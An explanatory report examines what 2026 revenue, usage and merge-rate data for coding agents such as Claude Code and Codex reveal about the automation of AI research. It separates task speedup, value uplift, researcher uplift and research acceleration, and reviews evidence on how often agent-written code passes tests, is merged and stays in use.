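# What sales and use of coding agents show about the automation of AI research

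## What would sales of coding agents have to show?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with limited human input. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. During 2026, coding agents became a business of tens of billions of dollars a year. Some observers took these sales as a sign that AI had begun to automate AI research, meaning all the work of making better AI models.

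Forecasters care about this because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their successors and each generation speeds up the next. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that such a process would end in an "intelligence explosion". In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such forecasts depend heavily on an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research. When the AI Futures Project lowered that estimate in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the change accounted for much of a three-to-five-year delay in its forecast date for the full automation of coding. AI companies publish little that would show how large the speedup is, and revenue figures are much easier to find.

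### What an agent does in a working session

Autocomplete, the older kind of coding assistant, proposes the next few words or lines while a programmer types. Early chatbots produced longer snippets, which the programmer copied into an editor. With either tool, the programmer still ran the code, read any error messages and worked out what to change.

An agent does that part too. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes action and verifies the results. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, someone asks for a "like" button. The agent reads the existing code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back the result for the person to check. If a test fails, the agent can read the error and try again without a new instruction. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) explains that Codex runs the same kind of loop on the user's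 own machine.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as done. The agent made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. An AI classifier estimated these shares from the transcripts. They exclude non-interactive use, a substantial part of all activity, so they probably understate how much work agents do unattended.

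A session with a coding agent can include real AI research work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimated that the job would normally have taken two to three days. The company sells Claude and chose this example, so it may not be typical.

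### How companies sell agents

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. Customers can pay for a subscription, usually a fixed monthly fee with limits on use, or pay for each token the model reads or writes. Many companies buy tokens through a cloud platform instead of from the developer.

Agents use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question, because at each step the model processes files, test results and the record of the session so far. When customers pay by the token, a long session of failed attempts can cost more than a short one that works. A subscription brings in the same fee however much the customer uses it. Under either arrangement, the payment normally doesn't depend on whether the agent finished the job.

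### What AI research involves besides code

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 meeting on the automation of AI research, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with AI company researchers, officials and forecasters. The report divides the work of AI research by two common job titles. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get scarce computing power. Both also read other people's work and communicate their own.

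Coding agents help most with engineering tasks. Anthropic reported that by June 2026 Claude could match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing what to aim for. Much of the disagreement about automation is over how much these gaps matter. Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight, and that researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which agents now do well.

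Toner and colleagues also set out the sceptical answer, which is that AI has so far taken over tasks that are unusually easy to describe and check. If so, fast progress on those tasks would only bring researchers to the next bottleneck sooner. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic has already reached such a limit, because its staff now produce code faster than people can review it.

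### The chain from spending to progress

An argument from sales of coding agents to faster AI progress has to connect seven stages: spending, use, finished tasks, value uplift, researcher uplift, research acceleration and faster progress. The inference from each stage to the next can fail.

1. Spending may not mean use, because companies buy subscriptions that sit idle and because revenue also moves with prices and accounting rules.
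2. Use may not mean finished tasks, because an agent can consume tokens on work that fails or that a person has to redo.
3. Finished tasks may not mean value uplift, because people may be finishing things that hardly needed doing.
4. Value uplift among customers may not mean researcher uplift, because most customers do other kinds of work and have different tools from the staff of AI companies.
5. Researcher uplift may not mean much research acceleration, because faster researchers can end up waiting for computing power to run their experiments.
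6. Research acceleration may not mean visibly faster progress, because new improvements may be getting harder to find or the growth of computing power may be slowing.

The second link is weaker than it looks from test scores. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned that people cannot necessarily delegate tasks of a given length to an AI that completes them half the time. Where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, automation may be worthwhile only at a success rate of 98% or more. For the third link, Anthropic's researchers could see from a transcript whether tests passed, but not whether anyone went on to use the code.

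Sales could also lead an observer to underestimate researcher uplift at the fourth link, if an AI company's staff have better models than its customers do.

### Four quantities that people confuse

People use "productivity gain" for at least four different things. Suppose an agent lets anyone write a program in a quarter of the usual time and helps with nothing else. A software engineer at an insurance company spends three quarters of the week programming, while a researcher at an AI company spends half the week on it.

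| Quantity | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task speedup | How many times faster a person does a given task with AI than without it | 4, for writing a program |
| Value uplift | How many times more valuable a person's whole output is with AI than without it, allowing for changes in which tasks they do | 2.8, for the insurer's engineer |
| Researcher uplift | The factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of a person doing AI research, with computing power held fixed | 2, for the researcher |
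| Research acceleration | The factor by which AI help speeds up a developer's overall AI progress, which also depends on computing power | 1.3, for the AI company |

The two middle values assume, as is standard in economics, that output is multiplied by the task speedup raised to the power of the share of time spent programming: $4^{0.75} \approx 2.8$ for the engineer and $4^{0.5} = 2$ for the researcher. The last value uses the rough weights in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. On those weights, people working twice as fast with no extra computing power improve AI methods about 1.46 times as fast. Better methods account for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, so overall progress is 1.3 times as fast. Other weights that Redwood Research considers plausible give values from about 1.15 to 1.4.

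Task speedup and value uplift differ because people change what they do once some tasks take less time. METR (2026) imagined an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes, where each document and each code change takes an hour. AI then doubles the speed of the code changes. The engineer's old day's work now takes six hours, a gain of 33%. The new day's work, four documents and eight code changes, would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between these two figures if the engineer divides the time sensibly. When METR instead assumed that each code change originally took five hours and that AI made it five times faster, the same two measures were 67% and 200%, and the gain in value was 124%.

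Asking how long today's work would have taken without AI tends to overstate how much AI helps. Today's work can include what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. An interactive dashboard for a researcher's data might have taken days to build by hand and still matter little to the project. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. All these figures are self-reported, and METR suspects that even the value figures are too high.

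Researcher uplift is harder to define. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, measures it by how much faster a company's employees would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, to exactly make up for losing their AI tools. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about Mythos Preview, a model then unavailable to the public, and the median answer was about four times as much output as without AI. Redwood Research guessed that uplift by its own measure was nearer 1.55 times, and complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell which quantity the employees had in mind.

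The same confusion can make compatible claims seem contradictory. In April 2026, Anthropic stated that AI's contribution fell well short of doubling the overall pace of the company's progress. In July, Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated from Anthropic's code output that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled the effective work of its researchers (Kwa 2026). As Kwa pointed out, Anthropic was describing research acceleration, while the July estimate measured researcher uplift, so both could be right.

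### Three readings of the sales

Sales perhaps most naturally suggest that coding agents work, since buyers would not keep paying for agents that don't. In *An update on AI's most important number*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, You and Bye (2026) treat revenue as a real-world check on how useful AI is, with customers paying OpenAI and Anthropic almost ten billion dollars a month. Buyers have to spend money, unlike people answering a survey, and a buyer who knows what the product does will pay no more than it is worth to them. Revenue also pays for the computing power behind the next models, so it can speed up AI progress whatever customers do with their agents. But revenue can also grow because more people adopt a product that has stopped improving. You and Bye acknowledge that the 2026 surge may be temporary, set off when coding agents became useful enough late in 2025,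 much as ChatGPT's launch set off an earlier surge.

Others think these sales show demand for coding agents but little about research. After software workers, the largest groups that Anthropic identified among Claude Code users were in business and finance; arts, design and media; and management. The share of sessions spent on data analysis and writing documents roughly doubled in seven months, to about 20%. A lawyer who uses an agent to build a script that flags missing clauses in contracts may find it very useful, but that sale doesn't show whether an agent can choose a good experiment. Toner and colleagues note that some observers see AI tools in research as mundane, comparable to spreadsheets replacing paper. Todd takes a middle position in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, arguing that AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not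 by enough to accelerate progress greatly. The problem with the view that sales show little about research is that AI research involves a lot of ordinary programming, and the models that write a bank's software can also write the code for an experiment.

Sales may also lag behind events inside AI companies, or miss them. Researchers there often work with new models before the public can buy them, and Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research speeds up enormously in secret, with few outward signs until the resulting systems come into use. A company short of computing power might sell less of it so that it can do more research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR examined Anthropic from the inside in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace on well-defined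 tasks. Nobody could have worked this out from revenue, but outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

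## How much is being spent on coding agents, and what does the spending count?

The most reliable revenue figures cover whole companies. Figures for coding agents alone are mostly estimates by outsiders, who use their own data to extrapolate from occasional company announcements. Every amount in the table is run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year.

| Date | Run-rate revenue | What it covers | Kind of evidence |
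|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1 billion | Claude Code | Secondary report |
| February 2026 | Over $2.5 billion | Claude Code | Company announcement |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | All of Anthropic | Company announcement |
| June 2026 | Over $14 billion | Claude Code | Press report |
| 10 August 2026 | $15.1 billion | Claude Code | Outside tracker |
| 10 August 2026 | $8.8 billion | Codex | Outside tracker, using an assumed share |
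| August 2026 | $40 billion | All of OpenAI | Press report of an internal message |
| September 2026 | $34 billion | AI coding tools for businesses | Investor's estimate |
| 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | All of Anthropic | Securities filing |

### Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic released Claude Code to the general public in May 2025, and the product's run-rate revenue reached $1 billion that November, according to a profile of the company by inter.capital. In February 2026 Anthropic said the figure was above $2.5 billion, more than double the level at the start of the year. The number of weekly users had also doubled since 1 January, so the growth over that period came mainly from new users, with little change in what each one paid.

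Later figures come from outside the company. *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that Claude Code passed $6 billion by the end of March, $10 billion by the end of April and $14 billion in June. Then growth almost stopped. TickerTrends, a data company that extrapolates from Anthropic's February announcement, estimated $14.26 billion on 6 July, $14.5 billion on 3 August after a small dip in between, and $15.12 billion on 10 August. The article attributes the slowdown to Claude Code having already won over the programmers who were easiest to persuade.

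Codex has better user figures than revenue figures. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June, over six times as many as in February. About a fifth of them were analysts, marketers and other office workers rather than developers. In July OpenAI moved Codex into its ChatGPT desktop app and began counting its users together with those of ChatGPT Work, an agent for research, documents and other office tasks. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) complained at the time that OpenAI had not explained what a person had to do, or how recently, to count as active. The combined count was 20 million by late August, and nobody outside the company can tell how many of those people use Codex to write software.

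OpenAI had published no revenue figure for Codex by August. TickerTrends estimated Codex's revenue at $8.83 billion by estimating OpenAI's revenue from businesses and assuming that 45% of it came from Codex. If that share stays fixed, Codex's estimated growth of 20.8% in four weeks, four times the rate for Claude Code, is just the growth rate of OpenAI's estimated business revenue.

### What Anthropic's filing settles

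Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and a 10 November amendment to the filing put its run-rate revenue at about $81 billion as of 31 October. Anthropic calculates this figure by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, 2026). The result can swing with holidays, and it can include fees from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its rules. It also relies on internal data that no outside party has verified (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). The figure covers everything Anthropic sells, including chat subscriptions and models for uses unrelated to coding.

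Anthropic's run rates seem to be decent measures of its pace, because they are close to four times its accounting revenue in the second and third quarters. Company documents described by Fortune (2026) show revenue of $4.73 billion in the first quarter, and the filing gives $11.56 billion for the second and $16.96 billion for the third. Four times the second-quarter figure is about $46 billion, and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* points out that this is close to the $47 billion run rate of May. Four times the third-quarter figure is about $68 billion, which is between the $65 billion that an investor gave for the summer, in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), and the $71 billion that Ehsan calculated for 30 September.

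The same arithmetic rules out a September report that Anthropic had passed a pace of $100 billion a year. At that pace, September alone would have brought in about $8.3 billion, leaving $8.6 billion for July and August together. That is a pace of roughly $52 billion a year, but Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. TickerTrends' estimate was also too high, though by less. According to Fortune (2026), it put the company at $74.1 billion in mid-August, perhaps a tenth above what the filing implies. Its estimates for Claude Code may be more useful for showing the trend than the level.

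OpenAI has no comparable filing to check against, and the $40 billion figure comes from an internal message by its co-founder Greg Brockman. You and Bye still add the two companies' revenue together, because Anthropic's growth came partly at OpenAI's expense and the total removes that effect. By their figures, combined run-rate revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. The total mixes two accounting methods, because when a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its own share.

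Growth also seems to have slowed within the year. The combined figure nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. Anthropic's accounting revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown to a temporary weakness in the practical quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals', mentioned claims of a seasonal dip, and expected growth to pick up again. October's 14% gain fits that expectation, although Anthropic warns in the filing that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

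### The $34 billion estimate

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, made the broadest estimate of spending on coding agents themselves. Its *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates that by September businesses were spending at a rate of $34 billion a year on AI coding tools, 7.7 times the previous year's figure. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) divides this into $24 billion for Claude Code and Codex, up from about $1 billion, and $10.1 billion for independent companies such as Cursor and Cognition.

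Menlo owns stakes in Anthropic and in OpenRouter, which supplied its figures on token use. Its report rests partly on a survey of nearly 400 US business decision-makers, which the polling company Morning Consult conducted between 8 and 26 September, as 岳 reported in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026). The respondents oversaw just over $4 billion of AI spending. Menlo's estimate for all business spending on deployed AI is $176.8 billion, so most of the total must come from the firm's own model of the market.

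TickerTrends' August figures for Claude Code and Codex add up to $23.95 billion, almost exactly Menlo's number for September. It is unclear whether the two estimates use different data, so the match is limited evidence that they are right. *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum*, by the market research company Gartner, fits them less well. It valued the whole market for enterprise coding agents at $9.8 billion to $11 billion a year in April, when Claude Code alone had supposedly passed $10 billion. The two figures may count different things. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares published totals for "the AI market" in 2025 that run from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion, a 40-fold range, and finds each correct for its own scope. The lowest total came from Menlo, whose new report gives $33 billion for the same year.

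The estimate that spending on coding agents had reached an annual pace of tens of billions of dollars by the autumn of 2026 looks reliable, but the exact figure is uncertain. Adding the published totals together would count some spending twice, because Cursor, Cognition and GitHub Copilot all buy access to Claude for use in their own products. A dollar that a bank pays Cursor can therefore appear again in Anthropic's revenue. Sales figures also leave out the work that AI companies' own staff do with agents, which matters most for the automation of AI research.

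### Users, tokens and prices

When customers pay by the token, revenue is the product of three quantities:

$$R = U \times T \times P$$

Here $U$ is the number of users, $T$ is the number of tokens each user uses, and $P$ is the average price of a token. For a subscriber, $P$ is the monthly fee divided by the number of tokens they use that month, so a higher usage limit works as a price cut.

The amount of finished work, $W$, depends on a quantity that no revenue report contains. Call it $k$, the number of tokens that agents use for each job they finish, including the tokens they spend on failed attempts:

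$$W = \frac{U \times T}{k}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives $R/W = kP$, the revenue per finished job. Sales are a good guide to the growth of finished work only while $kP$ stays roughly constant. Both factors can change, since harder jobs and lower success rates raise $k$ and competition lowers $P$.

Suppose a software company has 100 engineers who use coding agents. The table shows a starting month and two ways the next year might go.

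| | At the start | Agents use more tokens per job | Tokens become cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Tokens per user | 50 million | 150 million | 100 million |
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $2 | $0.67 |
| Revenue for the AI company | $10,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Tokens per finished job | 5 million | 12.5 million | 5 million |
| Finished jobs | 1,000 | 1,200 | 3,000 |

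In the middle case, the engineers let their agents read more files, try several approaches and check the results at length. Revenue triples, but finished jobs rise by only a fifth. In the last case, finished jobs triple while revenue stays flat, because the price of a token has fallen by two thirds. Token use triples in both cases, from 5 billion to 15 billion a month, so counting tokens would not distinguish these cases either.

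虎嗅网 reports that at more than 200 companies tracked by the analytics firm Weave, the number of active Claude Code users tripled in the first half of 2026 and the cost per user more than doubled, which implies that spending rose at least sixfold. Unlike in January and February, much of the growth came from heavier or more expensive use by each person.

Token counts have risen even faster than spending. On OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models, traffic from agents grew 37-fold between early February and the autumn, according to Menlo Ventures, while traffic from people grew fivefold. Agents now account for 80% of tokens there. These figures cover only one platform and include agents that do things other than coding.

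The amount of text in a token also varies between models. *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that recent Claude models produce about 30% more tokens from the same passage, so at an unchanged price per token, a customer would pay about 30% more for the same text. But Anthropic also cancelled a planned 50% price increase for its Sonnet 5 model, which left the price lower than planned. Without a figure for revenue per token, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

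Something close to the cheap-token case has already happened with open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Between September 2025 and September 2026, their share of the tokens used by US businesses rose from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%. As 岳 explains, their average price had dropped to about a third of its earlier level. Someone looking only at spending would have wrongly concluded that businesses were shifting away from open models.

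Subscriptions can hide growth in the same way. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that in July, as OpenAI removed some usage caps and repeatedly reset others, Anthropic raised the weekly limits on Claude Code by 50% and extended promotional pricing for one of its models. A subscriber who used all of the higher limit would have paid a third less per token. Claude Code's flat revenue that month is therefore compatible with growing use, but also with customers leaving for Codex, and the revenue estimates cannot be used to distinguish the two.

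### What repeat buyers know

Sales of coding agents may show that buyers think the agents' work is worth paying for, even if sales figures don't count finished jobs. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people value from what they choose.

The argument is weak for first purchases, when a buyer may know little beyond the advertising, but much stronger when the same customers return. Anthropic's largest sales channel by revenue charges developers and companies for each token with no minimum commitment, so an unhappy customer can cut spending at once. After a year of bills, abandoned attempts and code reviews, customers should have known what they were getting. According to Sacra, a research firm that compiled figures from the filing, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%. If this follows the usual definition, customers from a year earlier were now paying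 about nine times as much in total, counting those who had left as zero.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion. If the ninefold increase applied to that quarter's customers, they would account for about $12.4 billion of its $17 billion in revenue a year later. New customers who were just curious could then account for at most about a quarter of current revenue.

These customers also had a cheaper option in open models, which cost businesses an average of $0.13 per million tokens, against $0.70 for closed ones. Closed models still accounted for about 96% of spending on models, although a company that only wanted to look modern could have used open ones for about a fifth of the price. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, also found that 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against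 buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents.

The argument also supports a more favorable reading of the middle case in the table, where the cost per finished job rises from $10 to $25. An informed buyer who keeps paying presumably thinks the new jobs are worth at least $25 each, perhaps because they are harder. On this view, the jobs become more valuable even though their number barely changes.

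### Where that argument weakens

The argument assumes that the person who pays can see what the agent does. In a large company, an executive signs the contract, engineers use the tool and a finance department sees the bill. The executive may choose a supplier for reasons unrelated to results. In a survey of enterprises by the venture capital firm a16z, 65% preferred to buy from suppliers they already used where possible. Rojas argues that managers then keep the product out of habit, because they would rather extend a contract than retrain a team. If so, some renewals reflect the difficulty of switching rather than the agent's results.

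A company can also have an agent without relying on it. In an August survey reported in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), 17 of the 45 enterprises that had Anthropic's platform for building agents named it as their main one, compared with 52 of the 75 that had OpenAI's. The survey was small and covered agent platforms in general, so it doesn't show how many Claude Code subscriptions go unused. Unused capacity is mainly a problem with subscriptions, since customers who pay by the token are billed only for what they use.

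Payment by the token has a different weakness, because an employer can reward consumption. If a company sets each team a target for token use, or ranks employees on a leaderboard, staff have a reason to run agents on work that hardly matters. The bill then reflects how staff responded to the incentive. The share of revenue that comes from such schemes is unknown. By a rough calculation, if none of the older customers' spending was wasted a year ago and half of it is now, their useful spending would still have risen 4.5 times. Token targets could therefore badly distort the figures for a particular company or quarter without accounting for most of the growth.

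Fear of falling behind is harder to test, because payments don't show whether a buyer is frightened or satisfied. The source of the money offers a hint. Menlo found that 55% of the additional spending on AI came from new budgets, and the rest from existing software or labour budgets. A manager who moves money from another use has to decide that agents are worth more than whatever they replace. A manager with a new budget doesn't have to make that comparison, at least until someone asks for savings, so fear could more easily drive the spending. Menlo interprets the same figure as a sign that AI is creating new value, and the figure is consistent with both explanations.

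Buying driven by fear would naturally end in budget cuts. The totals showed little sign of cuts by the end of October. The Menlo partner Tim Tully said that businesses had not reduced their AI spending, and Anthropic's run rate had just risen by $10 billion in a month. But totals can hide what most customers are doing. About 11,900 of Anthropic's roughly 40 million customers provided 74% of its revenue over the preceding year, and the five largest provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Among the businesses in Menlo's survey, average AI spending rose to 4.7 times the previous year's level but the median rose to only 2.2 times, according to THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026). The ninefold retention figure probably reflects a few enormous accounts more than the typical customer. Some large accounts may also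 be companies that resell Claude inside their own tools, so their purchases reflect what their own customers are willing to pay.

Still, the median business more than doubled its spending, which is hard to attribute to a few enthusiasts. Repeat purchases are good evidence that many customers find agents useful, but weak evidence of how useful. An informed buyer expects a purchase to be worth at least its price, and may expect it to be worth much more. When token prices fall, as in the last column of the table, a buyer who once paid $10 for a finished job pays $3.33 for the same job, so sales fall relative to the value of the work.

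## How often does a paid agent finish the job?

A customer who pays by the token also pays for failed attempts, which can be long. According to *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), agents tend to fail late, after getting stuck in loops of flawed reasoning, whereas tools that follow a fixed series of steps tend to fail early, while looking for the right place in the code.

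Long reasoning also costs customers more, because they pay for the tokens, or pieces of text, that a model writes while reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored highest on Artificial Analysis's index of nine tests. It used almost four times as many tokens as the median model and averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, according to O'Shei (2026) in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*. It cost this much even though Anthropic had just lowered its token prices, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

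The same amount of finished work can therefore bring in very different revenue. Around the start of September 2026, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) compared models on 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications. Claude Opus 5 and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 each solved the task in 58 of 63 runs, but the runs cost $120 with Opus 5 and $75 with Fable 5.1. A customer who switched to Fable 5.1 would have paid over a third less for the same number of successful runs.

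### What counts as finished

An agent's work on a piece of software can be finished in three senses:

1. The tests pass. A program runs the new code and compares the results with the expected ones.
2. A reviewer accepts the change. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a programmer submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, then merges it into the main code, asks for revisions or closes it.
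3. The change stays in use. It does what somebody needed, and nobody has to undo or rewrite it.

Agents succeed most often on benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 bug reports and other requests from 12 open-source projects. In September 2024, an agent that passed the tests for 31% of them roughly matched the sixth-best agent on the public leaderboard. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.5%, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). The same model scored 80.3% on another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and 29.3% on a third, FrontierCode Diamond, so even this simplest measure of success depends heavily on the tasks chosen.

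Tests can also be wrong. OpenAI has pointed out that programmers often write tests for one particular change, and that these tests can reject other valid solutions. More often, though, tests seem to be too lenient.

### From passing tests to acceptance

METR (2026) directly compared how often models' patches pass the tests with how often maintainers would merge them. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches from five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (August and September 2025). By METR's counts, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, but the maintainers would have merged their patches on only about 21%.

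Part of that gap reflects how much reviewers vary. The same maintainers would have merged only 68% of a set of human-written patches that their projects had accepted. After METR adjusted for this, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests still failed review. Some were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem.

The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. Newer models also score higher on the tests than the study's best model, which passed about two thirds of the tasks. It is less clear whether acceptance has risen as fast. METR found that most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which would make reviewers more likely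 to accept a patch, but the study included no models from 2026.

Merge rates in public projects look better. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (February 2026) covers 8,106 pull requests in which agents tried to fix something. Maintainers merged 65% of them and closed 26% without merging, and 9% were still open. The merge rate ranged from 43% for Devin, Cognition's agent, to 82% for Codex. Pull requests weren't always closed because the code was bad. In 22% of the closed cases, someone else's pull request had already solved the problem, and in another 9% the discussion had stopped.

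People's pull requests are merged somewhat more often than agents'. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) cites two analyses of pull requests from roughly the first half of 2025. One found merge rates of 38% to 65% for agents and 77% for people, and the other found 84% for agents and 91% for people. The agent figures all come from models that are now more than a year old.

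Public merge rates are probably higher than METR's figures because people choose which tasks to give an agent and which results to submit. In *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025), successful requests to GitHub's own agent tended to be shorter and better defined than unsuccessful ones, with hints about which files to change and how. Users can also discard a bad attempt before any maintainer sees it.

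These rates also miss agent-written code that people submit under their own names. In *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026) studied vLLM and SGLang, two open-source projects for running language models. The projects' developers use AI tools heavily, but accounts labelled as bots wrote less than 0.2% of the merged pull requests. Agents presumably wrote far more, but GitHub's records don't show how much.

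### The 8% figure

The software company Atlassian recorded the discarded attempts as well. Between July and September 2024, its engineers tried an agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, inside Jira, the company's tool for tracking tasks and bugs. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) follows 663 issues (Jira's term for its entries) from the first request to the merge.

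| Stage | Issues remaining | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer asked the agent for a plan | 663 | 100% |
| The agent produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| The engineer approved the plan | 433 | 65% |
| The agent produced code | 376 | 57% |
| The engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 14% |
| Reviewers merged it | 56 | 8% |

The merge rate was 59%, but that counts only the issues that reached a pull request. The largest drop came one step earlier, when engineers opened pull requests for only 95 of the 376 issues for which the agent had produced code. Some engineers may have been trying out a new tool, or may have reused parts of the code by hand, so the agent could have been useful in more than 8% of cases. But Huang and colleagues describe the 8% as complete successes, which slightly overstates the agent's performance, because engineers could edit its plans and ask for new code along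 the way.

The 8% figure is out of date. It came from an agent that passed the tests on 31% of SWE-bench Verified, a third of Fable 5's score. But a better model could still lack information that this one lacked. The typical Atlassian issue was a quarter as long as the typical benchmark task, because colleagues explain the rest to each other in meetings and chats. The agent identified exactly the right files for 84% of the benchmark tasks but only 15% of a sample of Atlassian's own issues.

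By 2025 the results were better, though still mixed. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers use an agent on 33 open issues in projects they already knew, and the developers resolved about half of them. Those who handed over a whole issue at once succeeded 38% of the time, and those who worked through it in steps succeeded more often.

### After the merge

There is much less evidence about whether accepted changes stay in use. Even a merged change may not solve the problem that prompted it. Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026), in *Merged, but Did It Fix the Issue?*, labelled 1,051 GitHub issues by hand and found some where maintainers had merged related pull requests, none of which fixed the issue. Counting every merged pull request as a solution would wrongly mark those issues as solved.

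The closest thing to a measure of lasting use is how often companies undo their changes. Huang and colleagues cite a study by the economist Suproteem Sarkar, which compared 24 software companies that adopted agents with eight that didn't use the coding tool Cursor. The adopters merged more pull requests, with no measurable change in how often they reversed a merge or merged a bug fix. This suggests that agents didn't add many serious faults, but it is weak evidence of usefulness, because companies have little reason to reverse a harmless feature that no one uses.

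One project at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco did well in all three senses. In August and September 2025, a single engineer working with four agents built a digital signature service that the bank had planned for a team of four. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) reports that all integration tests passed, that the engineer accepted 90% of the agents' code without structural changes, and that no defects appeared after release. But this was one project, the engineer took part in the research, and several authors work for the bank. The engineer also had four years' experience with the bank's systems, which the study treats as a condition of success.

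### The newest models on whole jobs

Tests and merge rates both cover tasks that somebody has already cut down to a manageable size. Epoch AI instead gave leading models work that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would still have rejected every result or sent it back for changes.

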